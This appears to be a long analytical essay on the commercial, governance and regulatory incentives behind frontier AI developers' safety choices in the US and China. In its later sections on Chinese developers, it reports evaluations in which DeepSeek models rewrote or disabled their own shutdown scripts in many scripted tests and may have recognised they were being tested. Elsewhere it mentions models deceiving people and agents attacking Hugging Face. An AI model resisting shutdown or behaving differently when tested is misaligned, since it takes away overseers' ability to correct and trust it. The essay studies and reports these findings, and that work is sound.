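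The claim that safety research requires advanced models has become more convincing. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 to study the dangers of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have real misbehaviour to examine. This is a reason to give safety researchers access to such models, but they don't all need to work for a company that builds them.

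Amodei's own case for pacing weakens the argument further. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight and says that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This implies that safety researchers could make good progress in that time without a stronger model. A stronger model may even leave them worse off. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models increasingly do its safety research and that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

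The argument also assumes that the careful company will stay careful and know when to stop. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes he would notice in time. This seems the weakest part of the case, because a company that has spent years and billions of dollars reaching the frontier has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous test results in its own favour.

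### Pressure from staff

Employees can defend a mission or help overturn it. The OpenAI staff who threatened to resign in 2023 wanted Altman back, and many owned a stake whose value depended on the company surviving.

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. The same month, it emerged that departing staff risked losing their equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, was among those who objected, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Public embarrassment led OpenAI to change a policy that was easy to change, but it did not slow the company down. Fried concludes that OpenAI lost many of the people who cared most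 about safety over the whole period, and that their departures may have made it less careful.

Anthropic's reputation for safety at first helped it attract the sort of recruit that Amodei's mechanism relies on. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, moved there from OpenAI in 2026 because of that reputation, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He resigned on September 8, two months before his equity would have vested, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

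Coxon found Anthropic's safety work genuine and said its staff understood the stakes better than many at OpenAI. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In his resignation thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that Anthropic was locked in a race to build such AI first.

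Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, publicly agreed with part of this while working there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best and that its current models posed little risk, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. A company that tolerates such candour probably hears more bad news from its own researchers, though its leaders don't have to act on it.

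Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month, but the resignation doesn't appear to have caused it. He says he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also asks for much of what Coxon wanted, including coordination between companies and governments.

### When the mission cost money, and when it gave way

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In an early example, by the company's account, it had a working version of Claude in 2022 before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but held it back partly for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI then won the early consumer market. Anthropic's delay was a real sacrifice of speed, but the outcome also supports the claim that others will go ahead even if one company waits.

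A more recent case began in February 2026, when Anthropic would not agree to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

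The direct loss was modest, since Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, little more than 1 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue that the Los Angeles Times reports for the first half of 2026. The larger danger is to its other business, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection. Refusing may also have made the company more attractive to some recruits and customers. Even so, its leaders held their position when they couldn't have known how far the government would go.

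In the same month, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts the company's value at about $4 billion when it made that promise. Employees reportedly told one critic that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast. By October 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value above $1 trillion. Keeping the promise would have become far more expensive, and Anthropic's closest rivals had never made one as strict.

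The military dispute put one customer at risk, but Anthropic could have lost its place in the race if it had paused unconditionally. OpenAI's record fits the same pattern, since its board gave way in 2023 when it faced losing almost all the staff. OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement in the 2025 restructuring got more attention than it deserved. Fried doubts that the change matters much, because the Foundation kept its duties and its veto.

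Companies can also fall short on less demanding promises. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let embedded evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised in September. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and he says giving outsiders that much access has proved expensive and annoying.

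## What shapes safety choices inside large technology groups?

OpenAI and Anthropic need AI revenue or new investors to keep going. Google DeepMind, xAI and the AI teams at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong to groups that have other income, which should make it easier for them to wait. But a large group also has an older business that a rival's AI could take away, and a brand that an accident could damage. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder runs the company and controls the shareholder vote.

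| Group | Stated goal for AI | Who can stop a release | How AI fits its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Build AGI responsibly | Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive | Defends Search and attracts cloud customers |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence for everyone" | Mark Zuckerberg | Keeps people using apps that carry advertising |
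| Microsoft | Help organisations build their own AI | Satya Nadella and other senior executives | Sells cloud computing and office software |
| Amazon | Give cloud customers a wide choice of models | Senior executives | Sells computing power and other developers' models |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Understand the universe | Elon Musk | Rents computing power to xAI's rivals |

All these executives answer to a board, but Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes that elect their boards. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's votes but don't run the company.

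Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder. Both published safety frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't reduce enough, and Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its danger thresholds without suitable safeguards. Each company's own executives judge whether the condition applies.

### Can they afford to wait?

The four largest groups are all very profitable, but in their latest results only Microsoft earned more cash from its operations than it spent on data centres and other equipment. The figures below are in billions of dollars for July to September 2026, except where noted.

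| Group | Revenue | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 64.6 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Amazon | 201.9 | About 220 expected for all of 2026 | −42.4 over 12 months |

Alphabet could fund Google DeepMind from advertising for years. It made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), about $29 billion of it outside the cloud business. But its capital spending was a record, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Alphabet also borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter. Its share price fell by about a tenth after the results. Alphabet can survive without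 AI income, but its executives have to persuade investors that the spending will pay off.

Some of Google's researchers have felt that pressure. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left in August to co-found a public benefit corporation. He said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

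Microsoft seems best able to wait. It even repaid $4.85 billion of debt in the quarter, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can profit from a frontier model without having the best one itself.

A cloud company that slows down its own model can rent its expensive chips to someone else. Amazon (2026) reports that its cloud business earned $17.8 billion of the group's $28.1 billion operating profit and sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Amazon held back its own next model for six months, many of its customers could use Anthropic's Claude instead. If every developer slowed down, however, demand for computing power might grow more slowly. Amazon has told investors to expect its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, so, like Nvidia, it has more to lose from an industry-wide slowdown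 than from slowing down alone.

Meta has no cloud business of that size. It can use spare chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, but it has fewer ways to earn back the $135 billion to $145 billion it expects to spend on equipment this year.

### What an accident would cost

A company with billions of users has a lot to lose from a bad release. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after its first public chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement. The same month, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Within ten days, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

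Harming users can also be very expensive. Meta says its settlement over teenagers' mental health could cost about four-fifths of its third-quarter operating profit before the settlement charge is deducted. The case concerned social media, but a chatbot that harmed teenagers could lead to similar lawsuits.

Like customer demand, the fear of embarrassment mostly gives companies a reason to fix faults that users can see. It didn't make Microsoft delay its Bing chatbot, whose behaviour the company fixed only after the launch.

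### When a rival threatens the main business

Google had good reasons to be slow with chatbots. It had a capable one, LaMDA, in 2021 but mostly kept it from the public. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a startup because of the risk to its reputation. A chatbot also threatened Google's income, because people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on advertisements.

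The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that an established seller gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because some of the new sales replace its old ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary search earns Google 100 and AI search would earn it only 70. With no rival, releasing AI search would cost Google 30, so it waits. If a rival's chatbot would cut Google's earnings from ordinary search to 50, releasing AI search would gain it 20, so it has a reason to hurry.

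OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced Bard about ten weeks later. AI still threatens Google's search business. Search brings in half of Alphabet's revenue, and AI searches earn less than traditional ones, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* (2026). Google is putting more advertising into its AI products to close the gap.

Google still delays some models, but not always for safety. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro missed a June 2026 launch target by months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the model's coding scores weren't good enough. In July, Google launched a model for finding software flaws and at first offered it only to governments and trusted partners. Restricting access was a real safety measure, since Google gave up sales to limit misuse, but it didn't slow the development of stronger models.

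### Why have Google and Meta behaved differently?

Google and Meta both depend on advertising, which brought in 64 percent of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter and nearly all of Meta's. Their founders also have similar voting power. Yet the two companies have differed on whether to release model weights, what their safety policies cover and how much regulation to accept.

**Openness.** Google sells access to its Gemini models and releases weights only for Gemma, a smaller family. Meta gave away its Llama models for years but has since switched between closed and open models.

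What each company sells probably explains why Google keeps Gemini's weights private and Meta has given some of its models away. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, partly by selling AI to businesses, and publishing Gemini's weights would let other cloud companies sell it too. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so Meta lost little by giving them away. Releasing them also made Meta less dependent on rivals' models. When Meta had a stronger model to put at the centre of its own products, it kept the weights private.

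Alexandr Wang cited biological risk when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. That risk may well have influenced the decision too, but Meta later promised to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, which suggests that other considerations also mattered.

Google DeepMind published its first frontier safety framework in May 2024, nine months before Meta did. By February 2025, Google's framework covered models that might deceive the people overseeing them, while Meta's covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the danger. This promise also depends on what rivals do, because Meta's model may no longer meet the "uniquely" condition if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible.

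In July 2025, Google, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In August 2026, Zuckerberg warned about falling behind. The next month, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing.

Beliefs about AGI probably explain much of the difference in policy, since a company whose senior researchers expect AGI soon is more likely to write rules for it. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build AGI and worried early on about what it might do. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

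Google also sells to more businesses than Meta does, and business customers tend to want assurance about safety. Meta has been behind for more of the race. With only two companies to compare, no one can cleanly separate the effects of these differences from the effects of beliefs.

Google didn't always follow its better policy when it was in a hurry. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report. In August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini and reports to Pichai, so Hassabis, the company's best-known advocate of caution, no longer manages its main models.

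### Does a worried founder make a careful company?

If a founder's fears were enough to make a company careful, xAI should be one of the most careful developers. Its founder, Elon Musk, compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. In March 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in 2024 he backed a California safety bill that much of the industry opposed. When Amodei called for pacing on September 12, 2026, Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

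xAI's early record looks quite different. Musk incorporated the company in the same month that he signed the pause letter. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. xAI launched a stronger model, Grok 4, the next day, without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model. It published one in August.

The same month, xAI finalised its safety framework. One of its tests for loss of control was whether a model lied less than half the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK, a very lenient threshold. In January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and xAI tightened its restrictions only after governments began to investigate or block Grok.

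Musk could have delayed any of these releases with little risk that shareholders would remove him. He may have gone ahead because he fears his rivals more than an accident. Kahn writes that Musk co-founded OpenAI and later xAI partly because he worried about Google controlling very powerful AI. Armstrong and colleagues would call this high enmity. Musk has also argued that an AI built to seek the truth would want to preserve humanity, which would make other safeguards seem less urgent.

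Another explanation is that xAI started years after OpenAI and Google and had to catch up. Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta and expresses much less fear of AI than Musk, but he has also pushed his company to catch up quickly. This suggests that being behind can matter more than a founder's stated worries, although these are only two cases.

SpaceX profits from two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports that AI brought in $7.6 billion of the company's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, mostly from renting out computing capacity to customers including these two. AI also accounted for $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in capital spending. In October, five weeks after Musk endorsed pacing, SpaceX said it expected total capital spending to stay near that level.

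SpaceX, like Amazon, can rent out its spare chips only while other developers keep developing AI, so its income makes it easier for Musk to restrain Grok than to support the kind of shared limit that Amodei wants. These figures don't prove that the endorsement was insincere.

Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX, and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) attributes much of the drop in Alphabet's profit to a fall in the value of those shares.

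### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, three weeks before his change of job, Hassabis proposed a way for companies to accept more testing without each having to act alone. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and that polices them under government supervision. It would work like this:

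1. The body sets benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier-class, and updates them as models improve.
2. Developers share such models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body tests the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Government laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US, wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are open.
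5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Most of the plan concerns safety investment. Only the last step would clearly amount to pacing, and Hassabis doesn't say what would trigger it or how the body would enforce it.

A U.S.-led AI watchdog would appeal to Alphabet mainly because its rivals would face the same tests and delay. Clear rules would also protect it from sudden government action. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

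A large company can also bear the cost more easily. Suppose testing and paperwork for each model cost $50 million. Alphabet takes in that much in less than an hour. For the Chinese developer Z.ai, $50 million would be almost half of its 2025 revenue.

Alphabet could also lose, because an outside body could fail a Gemini model in which it had invested billions. In mid-2026, Google was about four months behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A slowdown that held every developer at its current level would have kept Google behind, while one that held back only the most capable models would have helped it catch up. How much Alphabet gained from a slowdown would therefore depend on details the proposal leaves open.

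### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Critics of Hassabis's plan worry that large developers could use the rules to hold back smaller competitors, and that a body funded by the developers would be too lenient with them.

The technology analyst Carmi Levy, whom Kahn quotes, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race. Its supporters included several people whose companies it would regulate. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk thought it was a good starting point, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it.

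Hassabis replies to the first worry that models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The Decoder says this sidesteps the charge. The exemption would protect most small developers, but not those close to competing with Google. A startup like Moonshot would face the full burden as soon as its model crossed the threshold, and a body that had consulted the established developers would set the first benchmarks.

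There is more evidence for the worry about leniency. Kahn cites a consulting firm, SLCG, which identified at least 13 brokerages it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk firms. FINRA gave the label to none in the first year it could apply it. A former head of enforcement also said that FINRA's fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

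Hassabis partly addresses this too. Axios reports that he wants a majority of the board to be independent, and he expects the body eventually to write tests that developers can't see in advance. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, goes further and calls for a clear plan to make the system mandatory and for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends similar changes to an earlier proposal from AI companies, along with a role for governments and civil society in setting the standards. Those changes would do more to prevent capture than exempting small developers.

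Musk has suggested that rivals review one another's models before release, according to Business Standard. Competitors would have a strong reason to look for faults. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate them and to copy whatever they learned, so a neutral body would still have to settle disputes.

The accusation of regulatory capture can also be unfair. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thought Hassabis's idea better than direct government regulation. But in September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture". That test is weak because a developer that sincerely fears a catastrophe may still refuse to slow down alone. A better test is whether a company accepts rules that could hurt it more than its rivals, such as one letting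 a regulator block its best model.

Even a strict American body would have limited reach. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that foreign developers would have little reason to submit to it beyond access to the US market. Kahn adds that a government could still build a dangerous model for its own military, since such a model would not need permission to go on sale.

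## What drives Chinese and open-weight developers?

Most of the foreign developers that an American standards body would have to persuade are Chinese. They answer to a government that can force a product offline, and they have much less computing power than their American rivals. Most of them let anyone download at least some of their models. Mistral, Nvidia and sometimes Meta do the same outside China. Releasing models this way changes a developer's incentives wherever it is based.

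### Six companies and their aims

| Company | Who controls it | Main income | Stated aim | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 67.4% | Paid access for software developers | "Exploring AGI" | Its parent fund bought Nvidia chips before US controls began |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Online retail and cloud computing | Artificial superintelligence | Runs a large cloud and designs its own chips |
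| ByteDance | Founders and private investors | Advertising | New approaches to general intelligence | Large data centres in China and abroad |
| Moonshot | Founders and investors, including Alibaba | Subscriptions and paid access | AGI | Too few to meet demand in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Public shareholders since January 2026 | AI models and services | AGI that benefits humanity | On a US trade blacklist since January 2025 |
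| MiniMax | Public shareholders since January 2026 | Consumer apps and paid access | "Intelligence with Everyone" | Its newest model, M4, supports Chinese chips |

The figure for Liang's stake comes from the Israeli news site Ynet (2026), which reports that DeepSeek was worth about $86 billion after a recent funding round. Like Zuckerberg and Musk, Liang can largely decide how much his company spends on safety. Moonshot depends more on outside money. It raised funds at a valuation of $35 billion in the summer of 2026, according to Interos' *China's AI Race* (2026), and demand for its Kimi K3 model was so high that it had to stop selling subscriptions.

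Nearly all of these companies name general intelligence as a goal. DeepSeek calls itself a research team "dedicated to exploring AGI", and ByteDance's AI unit, Seed, says it wants to push intelligence to its upper limit, according to UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*. MiniMax's slogan is vaguer and focuses more on wide access than on any particular level of ability.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone furthest in promoting superintelligence. In September 2025 he laid out three stages towards artificial superintelligence, which TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) summarises as general intelligence, then autonomous action, then systems that improve themselves. The last stage is recursive self-improvement. Wu said AGI would free people from 80 percent of routine work, while superintelligence would produce "super scientists" and "super engineers", according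 to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). Two months later he said the industry was entering the second stage. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025), an eyewitness account, describes the September speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

The speech was also a sales pitch, since Wu predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world, and Alibaba owns one of the candidates. His plan to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, with more to follow, is better evidence that he means what he said.

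### What Chinese rules require

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and register the chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The technical standard behind the assessment lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the state to infringing copyright, but loss of control is not among them. The company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them.

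Chinese regulators can act quickly on the risks they do cover. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba took the agent features of its Qwen app offline until it could work out how to comply with new rules on human-like AI services. ByteDance then did the same with its Doubao app (Trivium China, *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline*, 2026). No American developer has faced comparable regulatory pressure over a chatbot's personality.

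Beijing has mostly issued guidance on catastrophic risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts drafted under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it isn't binding. It also warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only remedy is to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models.

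Version 3.0, from September 2026, adds risks from models that deceive evaluators, hide their capabilities or acquire resources without permission. It still imposes no duties based on a model's capabilities, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis covered in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank has ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term.

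A draft export rule comes closer to regulating capability. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed requiring a licence to export a model's weights or source code if the model meets any of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance or usage.

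Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would also ban the export of systems that are very good at hacking, including those that can escape a test environment and copy themselves. The commerce ministry says one purpose of the draft is to keep AI under human control. But an export ban wouldn't stop a company from building a dangerous model or using it in China.

The draft rule also seems unlikely to stop most open-weight releases. The ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source technology. Colville notes that such licences usually take ten working days for physical goods, and that nobody knows how long they would take for a model. He expects Beijing to monitor releases more than obstruct them, though it could later use the same licences to delay or block one. The draft gives developers a reason to hurry, because it exempts anything already public.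 ChinaTalk points out that a company preparing a very large model would do well to publish the weights before the rule becomes final.

### Promises and published tests

Chinese developers have made voluntary promises that resemble Western ones. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed the AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the pledges that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In both, companies promise to search for severe threats before releasing a model, be open about what it can do, and make someone inside the company responsible for safety. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that signed in Seoul.

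The companies have published little to show that they keep these promises. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results published by launch day. Some companies may have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so these numbers can't be used to compare the countries. More tellingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests for hacking, biological risks and loss of control.

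Much of the detailed work on catastrophic risk comes from outside the companies. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, jointly publish a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses "red lines" for dangers that no developer should accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Concordia also runs a platform that tests models from many developers. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China* (2026), Concordia found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled, and in August that its risk scores had risen severalfold.

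DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its flagship model, V4 Pro. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Without the filters DeepSeek applies to its online service, in 40 percent of the relevant tests the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down, compared with 12 percent with the filters on. The model showed only limited ability to copy itself or deceive people. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, adds that all this happened in scripted tests, not in real use.

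Ynet also describes a similar test by another Beijing company, Fangcun AI, on the smaller V4.1 Flash. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown program 39 percent of the time. That fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. This looks more like an excessive drive to finish a task than a stable drive to survive. But Fangcun's researchers also think the model often recognised that it was being tested, so it could behave better or worse outside tests.

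Other developers have started to invest more in safety too. In October 2026, ByteDance's Seed set up a separate department for alignment (making models follow human intentions) and for preventing chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Its head reports directly to the head of Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. The unit is recruiting only ten researchers, but The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed promised it computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models. That would be a serious sacrifice, because chips are scarce in China. Seed gives a commercial reason for the investment. It thinks safety will decide whether customers can use agents on a large scale.

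### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, about a week after Concordia's results came out, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding when to release a model's weights. DeepSeek will rate each model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the policy.

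| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence that the model is safely below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

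Before releasing weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without its online filters, since people who download it won't have them. This may be the most useful part of the policy, given the gap between 12 and 40 percent in Concordia's tests.

The tiers work like a conditional commitment, because a model's tier depends on how it compares with other developers' models. If DeepSeek has a model slightly better at hacking than any open-weight model, that model is in L2. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a model that is better still, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and needs only the standard procedures, although it is as dangerous as before. Likewise, a model that matches the best American systems today is in L3 but will fall to L2 once they improve. Since Chinese models trail by about half a year, DeepSeek may rarely reach L3.

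This is somewhat logical, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. Google DeepMind and Meta have used similar reasoning in their frameworks. The red lines are supposed to apply regardless of what rivals do, but DeepSeek sets them by expert judgment, without fixed numbers, and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models.

The policy also doesn't slow research. If a model fails, DeepSeek can postpone the release of its weights, publish a different version or remove some abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), and it can approve the online service separately. DeepSeek has therefore promised to invest more in safety but has made no promise about the pace of its research. Selling access to a model that nobody else can host might bring in more money, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek is withholding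 weights out of caution or for profit.

### The state, the market or the chip shortage?

People who study these companies explain their behaviour in three main ways. Some see them as instruments of the state. An essay in Lawfare argues that Chinese firms adopt the government's priorities because they depend on its resources, and that tighter American export controls deepen this dependence. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Communist Party's goals constrain companies and scientists, and that some of what Beijing calls safety would be considered unsafe in freer societies. On this view, a company's promises matter little if they conflict with what the Party wants.

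Alibaba's record is hard to reconcile with the strong version of that argument. On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Alibaba has nonetheless released the weights of only some of its models. In early December it released those of a small Qwen 4 model, according to TechNode (2026), but it has not released those of its strongest model. Beijing's wishes also weren't entirely clear. Nine days before Xi's speech, news broke that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with a ban on public release among the options, according to CNAS (2026).

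Another explanation is that these developers are ordinary businesses operating within limits set by the state. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes a visit to China in May, during which Moonshot's technicians said that their research team wanted open models while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. The same disagreement could have arisen at Meta. ByteDance publishes some models and keeps others closed.

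The third explanation is that these companies are followers that look restrained because they have too few chips. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the draft export rule's threshold. Colville says OpenAI used roughly the threshold amount to train GPT-6 Astra. Two American visitors to China write in Lawfare that almost every AI researcher they met complained about a lack of computing power. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters in September 2026, the same month American chief executives called for pacing. Kimi K3, one of China's largest models, has 2.8 trillion.

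The chip shortage seems to be the best explanation of how fast Chinese developers move, so their slower progress is almost no evidence of whether they would agree to slow down. The shortage explains their release decisions less well, since a company short of chips could still keep its weights private, and some do. Those decisions look mostly commercial, while the state's influence is clearest in what reaches Chinese users. If Chinese developers suddenly had plenty of chips, they would probably speed up unless Beijing stopped them.

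### Why give a model away?

Training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists several ways a developer can still benefit from giving one away. A startup gets attention, which helps it find investors and staff. People who build on Qwen may buy more of Alibaba's cloud services. And a company with few chips can't serve many users itself, so it loses less by letting them run the model on someone else's chips.

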